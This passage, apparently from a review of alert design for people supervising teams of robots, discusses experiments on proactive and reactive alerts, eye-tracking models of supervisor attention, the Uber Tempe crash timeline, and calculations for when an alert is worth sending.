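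An open-ended order, such as "rescue any robot within 20 metres", gives the state machine a rescue whose target is unknown. Al-Hussaini and colleagues point out that the system must distinguish unknown targets from named ones, but their printed test checks only whether the rescue's target is one of the robots on a given list. Read literally, the test would miss an order to rescue any robot nearby, so the system could "prove" that no rescue will happen when one might. A safe version has to treat an unknown target as possibly being any robot.

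The speed-and-distance check that detects an impossible meeting also works for a disabled robot. Suppose robot 3 is disabled 400 metres from a meeting point, its top speed is one metre per second, and no teammate can reach it before 10:12. Even with an instant rescue and a straight route, robot 3 couldn't arrive before 10:18:40, so it would miss a meeting that ends at 10:15.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues describe these results as certain, but they are certain only if the last report is correct, the state machine matches the robot's software, the robot follows its orders, and the list of ways orders can change is complete. If a rescue worker can walk up to a robot and give it a new task, for example, the proof no longer holds.

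Old data are less harmful here than in the simulations. Every state the robot has entered since its last report was already reachable at the time of that report, so an old report makes the list longer without making it wrong. If the robot's last report had come from area 1, the rescue in area 2 would still be on the list, so the computer couldn't rule it out. An incorrect report is more dangerous. If the robot is still in area 2 but its estimated position has drifted into area 3, the system may guarantee that no rescue will take place just as the robot begins one.

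### The robot's own estimate

The simulations need an estimate of how likely each robot is to fail. Each robot could make this estimate itself, because it has the most recent information about its battery, motors and surroundings. Engineers call this self-assessment.

Before a task, a robot can simulate its route many times, using a model of the ground and its own abilities, and report the share of runs in which it arrives on time. Al-Hussaini and colleagues' system does this on a larger scale, for the whole team. During the task, the robot can compare its actual progress with what it expected. It can also use a detector trained on past failures, such as Ji and colleagues' cornfield detector, whose warnings were correct about half the time.

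A robot's estimate covers less than the team simulation does. Robot 3 may calculate a 70% chance of getting through the mud without having any information that robot 4 depends on it for radio contact. The team simulation can combine the two facts, but it needs well-calibrated estimates, meaning that robots that report a 70% chance of success should succeed about seven times in ten. Small errors can add up over a long route. A robot that has to cross six difficult stretches will finish 74% of the time if its chance on each one is 95%, but only 53% of the time if it is 90%, assuming the stretches are independent.

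The main difficulty is that the error that causes a robot to fail can also make it overconfident. If its map shows firm ground where there is mud, the robot will plan a route through the mud and predict that the route is safe. A second estimate based on the same map adds no protection. A sensor that measures something else, such as wheel slip, is more likely to reveal the mistake. Learned detectors have a similar problem in unfamiliar places. A detector trained in a cornfield has little basis for judging wet clay in a mine, and it may give no sign that its judgement is unreliable there.

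Communication delays can also make a good estimate useless to the supervisor. A robot beyond radio range may have calculated that it is likely to get stuck, while the supervisor's screen still shows its estimate from 15 minutes earlier that it would probably succeed. The robot can act on the newer estimate itself, for example by turning back, so designers have a reason to let robots handle some of these warnings without waiting for a person.

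### Predicting whether the supervisor will act

A supervisor does not need an alert about a robot heading for danger if they have already seen the problem and are about to fix it. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) adapts the fan-out formula into a model that estimates whether a particular supervisor will miss a particular problem.

An earlier conference paper, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, describes how three terms from the fan-out formula became measurements that the computer could update during the task:

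| Term in fan-out | What the model measures |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | The time from when a drone's path first crosses a hazard to when the drone is due to reach it |
| Waiting because the supervisor has not noticed | How long the supervisor takes to look at the objects involved |
| Waiting while the supervisor deals with other robots | How many times the supervisor's gaze settles on irrelevant objects |

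An eye tracker supplies the last two. The model combines all three into a probability that the drone will be damaged, and recalculates it every half second. When the probability passes a threshold, the hazard flashes blue on the map.

Suppose two supervisors each have a drone that will enter a hazard in 30 seconds. One looked at the drone's path straight away, while the other has spent the past 20 seconds looking at a different part of the screen. This model would predict a higher probability of damage to the second supervisor's drone and might alert only that supervisor. A system that considers only the drones would treat both cases the same.

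Participants supervised five simulated drones that flew in straight lines towards targets. The map contained 18 hazard areas, one of which jumped to a new position every four seconds, so a safe path could become dangerous. Participants could steer a drone around a hazard or send it to another target. When a drone arrived, they had to find an object in a photograph, and during that search the other drones kept flying but couldn't be given instructions.

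In the 2014 study, alerts based on the model halved the rate of damage compared with having no alerts. This result is the most direct evidence that predicting a supervisor's lapses can prevent harm. The model also worked well on variants of the original task. But because the comparison was with no alerts, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from modelling the supervisor and how much came from having any warning.

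Two experiments in an earlier paper by Gartenberg and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. In the first, 22 students received alerts at moments chosen by the model. The correct hazard flashed in one condition, and a hazard picked at random from the 18 flashed in the other. Participants averaged 1.86 instances of damage with the correct alerts and 3.95 with the random ones. They looked at 61% of the correct alerts and 25% of the random ones.

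When the predictions came at a suitable time but pointed to the wrong place, participants largely stopped looking at the alerts, and the drones suffered about twice as much damage. But the experiment had no group without alerts, so it can't separate the benefit of the correct alerts from any harm caused by the misleading ones.

The second experiment, with 45 students, compared the model with a much simpler rule that used no information about the supervisor and flashed the hazard as soon as a drone's path crossed it. The results gave no sign that modelling the supervisor reduced damage. Participants averaged 3.77 instances of damage with the model and 2.70 with the simple rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants using the same model in the first experiment averaged 1.86, which shows how much these averages can vary between groups.

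The two systems led to different mistakes. The simple rule gave its alerts about 41 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard, compared with 27 seconds for the model. With the earlier alerts, participants more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and failed to return in time. With the later alerts, they tended more often not to look at the problem at all, although this difference was less certain.

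If both systems prevent about the same amount of damage, the model's advantage depends on whether it reduces unnecessary interruptions. The simple rule alerts the supervisor to every dangerous path, including those the supervisor has already noticed. These unneeded alerts are a minor problem with five drones but could become a serious one with 20. An experiment that also counted alerts and measured the supervisor's performance on other duties would test the model's value better than one that measured only damage.

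### What eye movements leave out

The model can misjudge the supervisor in two ways. It may fail to warn someone who is looking straight at a drone without realising that it is in danger. If it treats every glance elsewhere as a sign of overload, it will also interrupt someone who has seen the danger and decided to deal with a more urgent problem first.

Alerts can also change the behaviour the model relies on. Suppose supervisors learn to trust the flashing hazards and stop scanning the map themselves. Their eye movements will then look like those of an overloaded person, even when they are only waiting for the next alert. A model based on how people behave without alerts may need new data once alerts are in use.

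Eye tracking sometimes fails. Gartenberg and colleagues had to exclude 14 of the 81 people they recruited for the two experiments because the eye tracker recorded no data or its readings were too poor. A rescue team can't exclude its only supervisor, so the system needs a fallback that works without eye tracking, such as the simple rule from the second experiment.

The simulated drones also made prediction easier than it would be in a mine. Their speed never changed, their planned paths were visible, and the computer had the position of every hazard. In a mine, if a robot's last report is five minutes old, the computer can't reliably calculate when the robot will reach the mud. It may then warn about a robot that has already stopped, or calculate that the supervisor has plenty of time when there is none.

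More recent work tries to rely less on maps that mark every hazard. For *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people supervising simulated robots in a tunnel and a cave. The robots needed help at low roofs, narrow passages and some junctions, and they sent images of possible survivors for the supervisor to verify. In the cave, participants supervised two robots but could see camera images from only one, which made it easier to overlook the other.

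Senaratne and colleagues then trained computer models to estimate, every five seconds, whether the participant was late in noticing that a robot needed something. This is closer to detection than to prediction, because the need has already arisen.

In the study's best reported result, a model using only eye movements identified 89% of the five-second periods in which a participant was late to notice. Adding basic information about the situation raised this to 92%, but its larger benefit was fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that the share of positive judgements that were correct rose from about 55% to about 72%. An earlier model for people supervising five drones caught 84% of the relevant cases, and half of its positive judgements were correct, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

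Senaratne and colleagues also used a stricter test than the earlier researchers did, evaluating each model on data from people who were not in its training set. The earlier researchers trained and tested their model on data from the same people, so it could have benefited from learning individual habits. They also examined only the moments just before a problem, whereas a working system has to make judgements throughout the mission, including long periods when nothing is wrong.

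Even at 72%, more than a quarter of the positive judgements would be mistaken. A designer could require several in a row before sending an alert, but the robot would then wait longer for help. Senaratne and colleagues tested their models on recordings, without sending alerts, so their results can't show whether a reminder at those moments would have helped. The system would also need recent data from the robots. An eye tracker can show that the supervisor hasn't looked at robot 3 for a minute, but if robot 3 is out of radio contact, the system can't tell whether there was anything to notice.

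## Do alerts improve supervisors' decisions?

Alerts help supervisors of robot teams react faster. There is less evidence that alerts improve decisions, and hardly any on whether a proactive alert works better than a reactive one with the same content. The three main experiments so far used simulated robots or recordings of robots, and in two of them most participants were students.

### Alerts and suggestions in a rescue mission

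The most direct test is reported in *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024). People supervised simulated search-and-rescue missions with a version of the alert system that simulates a mission many times to find orders likely to fail. This version also suggested tasks for the robots, choosing candidates by rules of thumb and then simulating the mission forward to estimate how they would turn out. The researchers settled the design in preliminary studies and tested it in a larger final study.

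Supervisors made better and faster decisions with the system's help and achieved more in the mission. They needed little training to use it. The paper's abstract reports these results without a sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell how important the improvements were.

The results also come from testing warnings and suggestions together. A warning that robots 1 and 2 have a 38% chance of missing their meeting leaves the supervisor to find a remedy, while a suggestion to send robot 4 with new orders for robot 2 supplies one. A supervisor who accepts the suggestion may decide well without understanding the danger, and will then be no better prepared for a problem that comes without a suggestion. Measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment in which one group gets only warnings and another gets only suggestions.

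Whether a decision counts as better also depends on how researchers score it. If they use the same simulation that produced the suggestions, people who follow the suggestions will score well even if the simulation doesn't resemble a real disaster area. Measuring mission results avoids some of this circularity. But if the alert system and the simulated mission share assumptions about how often robots break down, the alerts will look more accurate than they would be in the field.

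Al-Hussaini and colleagues also found that, among people who had alerts, those with more trust in automation performed better. But alerts didn't necessarily help those people more. Suppose trusting supervisors score 70 without alerts and 80 with them, while sceptical supervisors score 60 and 70. The trusting supervisors score higher than the sceptical ones when both have alerts, but alerts raise both groups' scores by ten points.

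A stronger claim is that people high in agreeableness (a tendency to cooperate) and conscientiousness (a tendency to be careful and organised) benefited the most. Agreeable people may be more willing to follow suggestions, which helps as long as the suggestions are good. Testing several traits also makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance, so one study is not enough to justify selecting supervisors by personality questionnaire.

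### Faster help for drifting robots

Bahodi and colleagues tested whether a warning icon helps people notice a robot that has left its path. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, aged 19 to 28. Ten had some experience with autonomous robots, usually vacuum cleaners or lawnmowers. One person preferred to watch the robots without helping them, so the analysis covers the other 21.

The simulated robots swept back and forth across a map, as a survey drone or farm robot might. Every five seconds, the software picked a robot at random and made it veer 15 degrees off its path. After six seconds of drifting, the robot either returned by itself or stopped until the participant rescued it. Participants could step in at any time by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and clicking a point on its path. A robot earned ten points a second on its path, five while drifting and none after stopping.

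Each participant completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, in varying order, supervising three or six robots with or without warnings. In the sessions with warnings, an orange icon appeared in the list when a robot began to drift. In the others, participants had to spot the drift on the map. With six robots, participants had twice as many places to check, but each robot drifted about half as often because the total number of drifts stayed about the same.

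The table shows how much the warnings changed the results on average.

| | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to redirect a drifting robot** | 1.0 seconds shorter | 2.1 seconds shorter |
| **Robots that stopped, per session** | 0.5 fewer (could be chance) | 1.5 fewer |
| **Total time off the path, per session** | 8.7 seconds less (could be chance) | 19.7 seconds less |
| **Points, per session** | 61 more (could be chance) | 172 more |

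With six robots, participants reacted 2.1 seconds sooner, which is a third of the time they had before a robot might stop. The gain in points was much smaller. It was 172 points, about 2% of the 9,000 that six robots would earn in a session if they never left their paths. The robots spent most of their time on their paths anyway, and a short drift lost few points.

The warnings seem to have helped more with six robots than with three, as one would expect if warnings save people from searching the map. However, Bahodi and colleagues tested the two team sizes separately and didn't test whether the benefit was reliably larger with six robots.

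By the definitions used here, the orange icon was a reactive alert to the drift and a proactive alert to the stop, which it preceded by up to six seconds. A red icon marked robots that had already stopped. According to the caption of the paper's screenshot, the sessions without warnings left out the orange icon, which implies that the red one remained. If so, the experiment compared a reactive alert alone with the same alert preceded by a warning, and shows that the warning helped. But another passage implies that the list signalled neither drifts nor stops in those sessions, so this reading is uncertain.

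### Helping robots that don't need it

Because they reacted faster, participants with warnings usually reached a robot before it could recover by itself, so they helped some robots that didn't need it. When participants supervised six robots without warnings, a median of 18% of drifts ended with the robot returning to its path by itself, compared with zero in the other three conditions.

These unneeded rescues may have been common. A session could include about 30 drifts. At a rate of 18%, about five robots would have recovered without help, compared with a median of two that stopped. On these rough figures, a robot that nobody helped was more likely to recover than to stop. The orange icon was always correct that a robot was drifting, but as a forecast of a stop it may have been a false alarm more often than not.

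In the game, rescuing a robot that would have recovered on its own took a few clicks and even earned points, because the robot returned to its path sooner. In a mine, it would take the supervisor away from the other robots. Most participants (81%) said they tried to redirect drifting robots themselves instead of waiting. Some didn't know whether a robot would recover. One suggested showing the chance of recovery, so that they could turn to something else when it was high.

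*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in an automated vehicle. Its explanation is that people feel pressure to act, and the alert reassures them that doing nothing can be the right response. This suggests that counting how often people respond to alerts is a poor way to measure whether the alerts work, because some of the best alerts may lead to no action.

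### Watching the list instead of the robots

In interviews afterwards, more than half of Bahodi and colleagues' participants said that when warnings were available, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their paths, and no longer to check on them. One participant started by watching the robots, then realised it was "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another responded to each warning at once, lost sight of the other robots, and returned to the list to find that another robot had gone astray.

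Bahodi and colleagues conclude that explicit alerts draw people's attention to the list and may weaken their situation awareness. Their evidence for this is participants' self-reports, since they used no eye tracker and didn't test what participants knew about the robots. Six participants still preferred the map, and five proposed putting the warnings there, so that people could see an alert and its surroundings together.

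Watching only the list was sensible in this game because the icon appeared for every drift, so participants needed little from the map until it was time to click. A real supervisor would lose more by ignoring the map, because a list can show that robots 3 and 4 have problems but not that they are in the same tunnel and one is blocking the other. The sessions were also too short for participants to learn what happens when the alerts fail, and novices had no established habit of scanning the map.

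One participant said in an interview that they had wanted to switch off a robot that kept drifting, accepting the lost points to save attention for the other robots. The game did not allow this, but a supervisor in the field might well do it, and might do it sooner if an alert showed how often the robot had failed.

### A prediction with no measurable benefit

The orange icon showed participants something they could also see on the map. In *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017) tested whether it helps to add a computer's judgement of how much danger each robot is in. The 24 participants, aged 21 to 34 and mostly undergraduates, watched replays of missions in which two drones searched a small indoor arena for a fire, collected water to put it out, and followed a ground robot that played an intruder.

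An operator watched videos of 16 missions and rated, from moment to moment, how important each drone was and how much risk it faced. The researchers trained neural networks on eight missions to predict these ratings from flight data, and tested them on the other eight. On a conventional screen, the software automatically selected the more important drone and showed an alert on the map when a drone's predicted risk passed 25%. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more important drone and a cloud of smoke surrounded one in danger.

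In the shorter account of their system, Al-Hussaini and colleagues cite this work as a predictive approach related to their own. But the networks estimate current risk, from 0% (complete safety) to 100% (an accident), without estimating when an accident would happen. A high reading might come early enough for someone to prevent a crash, but the lead time is unknown.

Roldán and colleagues measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stopped each replay twice, blanked the display and asked ten questions each time, such as where the drones were, what they were doing and what they would do next. They compared the answers with what was happening in the mission. They measured workload with NASA-TLX, using a scale that goes well beyond the usual maximum of 100.

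| Interface | Situation awareness (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.91 | 853 |
| Conventional with prediction | 14.33 | 915 |
| Virtual reality | 16.25 | 638 |
| Virtual reality with prediction | 16.46 | 740 |

People had better situation awareness and reported less workload in virtual reality than with the conventional screen, and both differences were statistically significant. The prediction had no significant effect. When it was provided, average workload was higher on both interfaces, while situation awareness was slightly lower on the screen and slightly higher in virtual reality.

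This is weak evidence that prediction doesn't help, because the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. Every participant used one conventional interface and one in virtual reality, but nobody used the same kind of interface with and without prediction, so any test of prediction has to compare 12 people with 12 others. With groups of that size, a medium effect (half a standard deviation) would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Roldán and colleagues put the chance of detecting an effect at only 30% even for their main comparison, between conventional and virtual reality interfaces.

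The networks' accuracy is also hard to judge. After the researchers applied thresholds, the risk estimates were wrong 5.1% of the time for one drone and 1.6% for the other. But the risk was usually below 20%, with a few peaks that the networks often underestimated. If a drone is in serious danger for 2% of a mission, a system that never gives an alert is right 98% of the time. A supervisor needs to know how many of the dangerous moments the system caught, and the error rates don't show that.

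Participants' comments suggest another reason for the result. Three complained about the amount of information on the conventional screen with prediction, and three found some of its variables hard to understand. Roldán and colleagues think people may need training before they can interpret such cues. On that screen, the prediction also replaced manual selection of the drones, so any effect of the risk alert can't be separated from that of losing manual control.

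The main limitation is that participants could only watch the drones. They couldn't send one home or change its route, so the experiment measured what they knew and how hard they felt they were working, not how they made decisions. With only two drones to follow, they may also have needed little help choosing where to look.

### Reacting faster or deciding better

A supervisor can react quickly and still decide badly. Suppose robot 3 loses four minutes of searching if it detours around the mud and 20 if it gets stuck. If the detour always works, it is worth taking when the chance of getting stuck without it is above 4/20, or 20%. A supervisor who orders the detour two seconds after a warning of a 5% chance has made a worse decision than one who checks the camera for half a minute and then lets the robot continue.

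Bahodi and colleagues' game required few decisions about whether to intervene or which robot to help first. Redirecting a drifting robot always earned points, so participants had no reason to leave one alone except to help another. They seldom had to choose between two drifting robots. A new drift began every five seconds and lasted at most six, so two drifts overlapped for at most about a second. The experiment therefore mainly measured how fast people notice a problem and act on it.

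Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, so noticing them matters, but faster reactions don't guarantee a better mission. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) found that operators who saw every alarm detected failures and victims sooner than operators without alarms, yet searched no more ground and found no more victims. A few seconds saved on each problem may be too little to change the result, or the operators may have been busy with other work that the alarms didn't speed up.

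A forecast can change a person's decision. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people working with a single robot aborted tasks more often when the robot predicted how well it would do. The paper suggests that the prediction gave them an idea of how difficult the task was. This is closer to what a proactive alert should do, because people used the prediction to choose a different action.

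Supervisors who abort more tasks are not necessarily making better decisions, though. An abort is a good decision if the robot would probably have failed and the failure would have had serious consequences, but not if the robot would probably have succeeded. Given the time lost to each outcome in the mine, a supervisor who recalled robots at a 10% risk of getting stuck would lose more searching time than one who ignored the forecast. To judge the decisions, researchers need to know the chance of success in each case and the consequences of each outcome.

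A supervisor's decision should be judged by the information available at the time. If a well-calibrated alert gives a robot a 70% chance of getting stuck, ordering a detour is right even if the robot would have got through. Counting the detour as a mistake would penalise the supervisor for using the forecast properly.

### Early alerts against late ones

None of these experiments clearly compared a proactive alert with a reactive one that had the same content. Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested adding alerts and suggestions, and Roldán and colleagues tested adding a risk estimate. Bahodi and colleagues may have compared a warning with a later report, but only if the red icon remained in every session.

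Studies that compare one alert with another usually vary something other than timing. Both alert rules in Gartenberg and colleagues' second drone experiment gave warnings before any damage occurred. In *A comparison of audible visual and multi modal communication* (2024), 50 participants answered requests from simulated robots that used sound, visual signals or both. That design can show which signal keeps a supervisor better informed, but not whether the robots should have asked earlier.

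The missing comparison matters because reactive alerts are usually cheaper to build and may provide much of the benefit. In an invented example, ten robots get stuck during a shift without alerts and each waits 12 minutes for help, so the team loses 120 minutes of robot time. With proactive alerts alone, the supervisor keeps four robots from getting stuck, but the other six still wait 12 minutes each, so the team loses 72 minutes. With reactive alerts alone, all ten get stuck, but each waits only five minutes, so the team loses 50 minutes.

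An experiment that compared proactive alerts only with no alerts would correctly show a 40% reduction in lost time, but a designer who relied on that figure would choose the worse system. Proactive alerts could be the better choice if getting stuck often destroyed a robot, because a prompt report afterwards can't undo the loss. A designer who plans to use both kinds would also want to know how much the proactive alerts add to the reactive ones.

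### An experiment that would isolate prediction

An early alert normally gives the supervisor more time than a late one, and it contains a forecast instead of a fact. If people do better with the early alert, either difference could be the cause. An experiment could separate the two by giving supervisors the same missions under four conditions. In the mine example, robot 3 drifts off its path at 10:02 and may get stuck at 10:05.

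| Condition | Message at 10:02 | Message at 10:05, if robot 3 gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **No alerts** | None | None |
| **Late report** | None | "Robot 3 is stuck" |
| **Early report** | "Robot 3 is off its path" | "Robot 3 is stuck" |
| **Forecast** | "Robot 3 is off its path and will probably get stuck" | "Robot 3 is stuck" |

Comparing "no alerts" with "late report" would show how much a reactive alert helps. Comparing "late report" with "early report" would show how much it helps to hear about the precursor in time to act. The early report is already proactive because it arrives before the stop, but the supervisor still has to make the prediction. Only comparing "early report" with "forecast" would show how much the computer's prediction adds.

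An experiment comparing proactive and reactive alerts would need to give both the same colour, sound and position on the screen. Neither could recommend an action, since a recommendation might help for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Some drifting robots should recover by themselves, and forecasts should be wrong about as often as they would be in practice, because otherwise the experiment would measure the value of perfect forecasts.

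Supervisors would also need real choices, so detours must have a drawback that sometimes makes leaving a robot alone the correct decision. Two robots should sometimes need help at once. The supervisor should also have another duty, such as reporting to a rescue commander, because an alert that saves a robot but leads the supervisor to neglect that duty may not be worth having. Researchers could then measure response time, decision quality, the number of failures and the overall result separately.

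The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two conditions, researchers need about 34 people if everyone tries both, or 64 in each group if each person tries only one. They would need more to make all three comparisons reliably. Sessions of an hour or longer, with people who have practised the job, would show whether the benefit lasts once the alerts become familiar.

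A forecast probably helps more when supervisors would find it hard to make themselves. Most supervisors who hear that a robot has left its path and is heading for mud can guess what may happen, so a forecast might add little. It might add more when one robot's breakdown makes another miss a meeting, which is harder to foresee. The experiment should include both kinds of problem, because a result from one may not hold for the other.

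## How early should a warning come?

A warning has to come early enough for the supervisor to prevent the failure, but earlier warnings are more likely to be wrong. The latest useful time for a warning depends on how long the supervisor and the robot take to respond. How early it can usefully come depends on how quickly the forecast becomes unreliable as it extends further ahead, and on how much harm a needless alert does.

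### The lead-time budget

To prevent a failure, an alert must come early enough for the supervisor to notice it, finish or leave the current task, work out what is wrong, and decide what to do. The lead time must also include the time the robot needs to carry out the order.

Suppose robot 3 will drive into mud at 10:05 and needs 60 seconds to receive an order, stop and turn round in a narrow tunnel. The supervisor is examining a possible survivor on robot 1's camera. With invented times, the budget looks like this:

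| Stage | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 4 s | 10:03:15 |
| Leaving the current task | 20 s | 10:03:19 |
| Understanding the problem | 12 s | 10:03:39 |
| Deciding and entering the order | 9 s | 10:03:51 |
| Robot's response | 60 s | 10:04:00 |

The total is 105 seconds, so the alert has to come by 10:03:15. An alert at 10:03:30 would still be proactive, because an order could reach the robot by 10:04. But this supervisor would send it 15 seconds too late.

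A budget based on average times will often be too short. If the supervisor is talking to the rescue commander, leaving the task might take 60 seconds instead of 20, and the alert would have to come 145 seconds ahead, at 10:02:35. Designers should therefore allow enough time for, say, 95% of the supervisor's responses, and more if other robots may be waiting for attention.

Gartenberg and colleagues measured response times in experiments with five simulated drones. In the first, participants took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond to a correct alert, which seems to mean the time until they looked at it. In the second, they took 5.5 or 7.3 seconds to act after looking, depending on the alert rule. Looking and acting therefore took about ten seconds in total, counting only the alerts that people responded to.

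### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of a warning that came far too late. It involved one vehicle and one supervisor. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its accident report:

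| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the software detected no emergency |
| 1.2 | The software detected an emergency and began a one-second pause, with no emergency braking and no alert |
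| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The alert would have had to come about four or five seconds before the crash. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, and the NTSB calculated that the SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. Together these make about five seconds, but four might have been enough because a car covers less ground while braking than it would at full speed in the same time. Even without the pause, an alert at 1.2 seconds would have been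 too late for an operator who needed three seconds to respond.

Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator was supposed to notice the emergency without an alert, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

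A robot can act on a warning that comes too late for a person. Volvo simulated its own collision-avoidance system, which Uber had set to switch off during automated driving. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. Without any driver response, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that when a person has too little time to respond, the robot should act first and inform the supervisor afterwards.

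After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Why not warn much earlier?

According to Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an earlier collision warning is more likely to be unnecessary because a sensor may have made a mistake or the hazard may disappear by itself.

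The chance that a hazard will disappear on its own usually grows with the lead time. Suppose a drifting robot has a 10% chance of correcting its course in every ten seconds, and gets stuck if it is still drifting when it reaches the mud. A robot one minute from the mud will get stuck 53% of the time (0.9⁶), but a robot three minutes away will get stuck only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). Even if the system calculates these chances perfectly, 17 out of 20 warnings given at three minutes will be needless.

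Some long forecasts are reliable. If a robot uses power at a steady rate and its battery won't last the journey back, the system may be able to warn the supervisor an hour ahead. Forecasts get worse quickly when the outcome depends on what the robot, its teammates or the supervisor will do next.

Rare failures cause a further problem, even for a detector that seems accurate. The share of alerts that turn out to be correct is the positive predictive value. It depends on three numbers:

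- the base rate, r, which is how often the problem occurs among all the occasions on which the system checks for it
- the hit rate, h, which is the share of real problems that trigger an alert
- the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of harmless situations that trigger one

Correct alerts make up r × h of all checks, and false alarms make up (1 − r) × f. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

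positive predictive value = r × h / [r × h + (1 − r) × f]

The table applies this to two detectors, each making 10,000 checks. The base rate is 1%, so each detector checks 100 real problems and 9,900 harmless situations.

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 95% | 80% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 5% | 1% |
| **Correct alerts** | 95 | 80 |
| **False alarms** | 495 | 99 |
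| **Positive predictive value** | 95 / 590 = 16% | 80 / 179 = 45% |

The sensitive detector catches 95% of problems, yet only 16% of its alerts are correct, because harmless situations outnumber real problems by 99 to 1. If 10% of situations were real problems, 68% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A test with an unusually high proportion of real problems will therefore make a detector's alerts seem more reliable than they will be on a mission.

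A longer forecast can also raise the base rate, since a robot is more likely to fail in the next ten minutes than in the next ten seconds. An alert that covers ten minutes may therefore be correct more often, but it gives the supervisor little idea of how soon to act.

### When is an alert worth sending?

An alert that is usually wrong may still be worth sending if the failure would be serious. Let p be the probability that the failure will happen if nobody acts. Let C be the cost of a needless alert, and B the loss that a correct alert avoids, after subtracting the time spent on it. On average, sending the alert gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worth sending when

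p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

If a needless alert wastes 20 seconds of the supervisor's time and a correct one saves 300 seconds, the threshold is 20 / 320, or about 6%. The same rule gives the 20% threshold for a four-minute detour that avoids a 20-minute delay, because C is 4 minutes and B is 20 − 4 = 16 minutes, so the threshold is 4 / (4 + 16).

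Both detectors in the table pass the 6% test on average, but the cautious one saves more time, at 80 × 300 − 99 × 20 = 22,020 seconds compared with 18,600 for the sensitive one. If the two differ only in their alert threshold, the sensitive detector sends all the cautious one's alerts plus 411 more. Only 15 of those extra alerts (3.6%) are correct, so as a group they fail the 6% test. The sensitive detector would save more time overall if each correct alert saved more than about 530 seconds, as it might if getting stuck meant losing the robot.

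Lead time affects both sides of the rule. An early alert usually has a lower p, because the robot has more time to recover on its own. A late alert has a lower B, because the supervisor may not be able to respond in time. If only half of the correct alerts come early enough to prevent a failure, the average saving falls from 300 seconds to about 150, and the threshold rises to about 12%.

For the drifting robot, the chance of getting stuck exceeds 6% once the robot is within about 260 seconds of the mud. The budget above requires at least 105 seconds. An alert anywhere between those times passes the test, but the formula only compares sending an alert now with never sending one. Often the system can wait, and some robots will recover in the meantime:

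| Lead time | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 180 s | 15% |
| 145 s | 22% |
| 105 s | 33% |

Waiting until 105 seconds avoids the most needless alerts, but leaves no time to spare if the supervisor is slow. An alert at 145 seconds, the time allowed for a supervisor in the middle of a conversation, is a reasonable compromise. An earlier alert is also less disruptive because the supervisor can deal with it at a convenient moment, an advantage the table doesn't include.

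The rule also treats each alert separately. At a probability of 6%, about 15 out of 16 alerts are needless, and supervisors who get many needless alerts may stop responding. Each needless alert then does more harm than the loss of 20 seconds, so the threshold should be higher.

### Do people prefer to hear about a failure in advance?

These calculations leave out how people react to early warnings. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that a robot gave before and after a failure. The wheeled, one-armed robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. In each video, either the screw bin was empty, an experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach.

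The robot's software used a behaviour tree, which divides a task into steps and determines what the robot does if one of them fails. On its own, the tree detects a problem only when an action fails. For the proactive version, the researchers added assumption checkers, which test whether the conditions for the robot's actions hold. Some run before an action, some run after it, and some run continuously, such as the one that checks whether the camera image is up to date. When a check failed, the robot could explain the problem before attempting an action that would probably fail. The researchers inserted the checkers by hand, so the robot could predict only the kinds of problem they had thought of.

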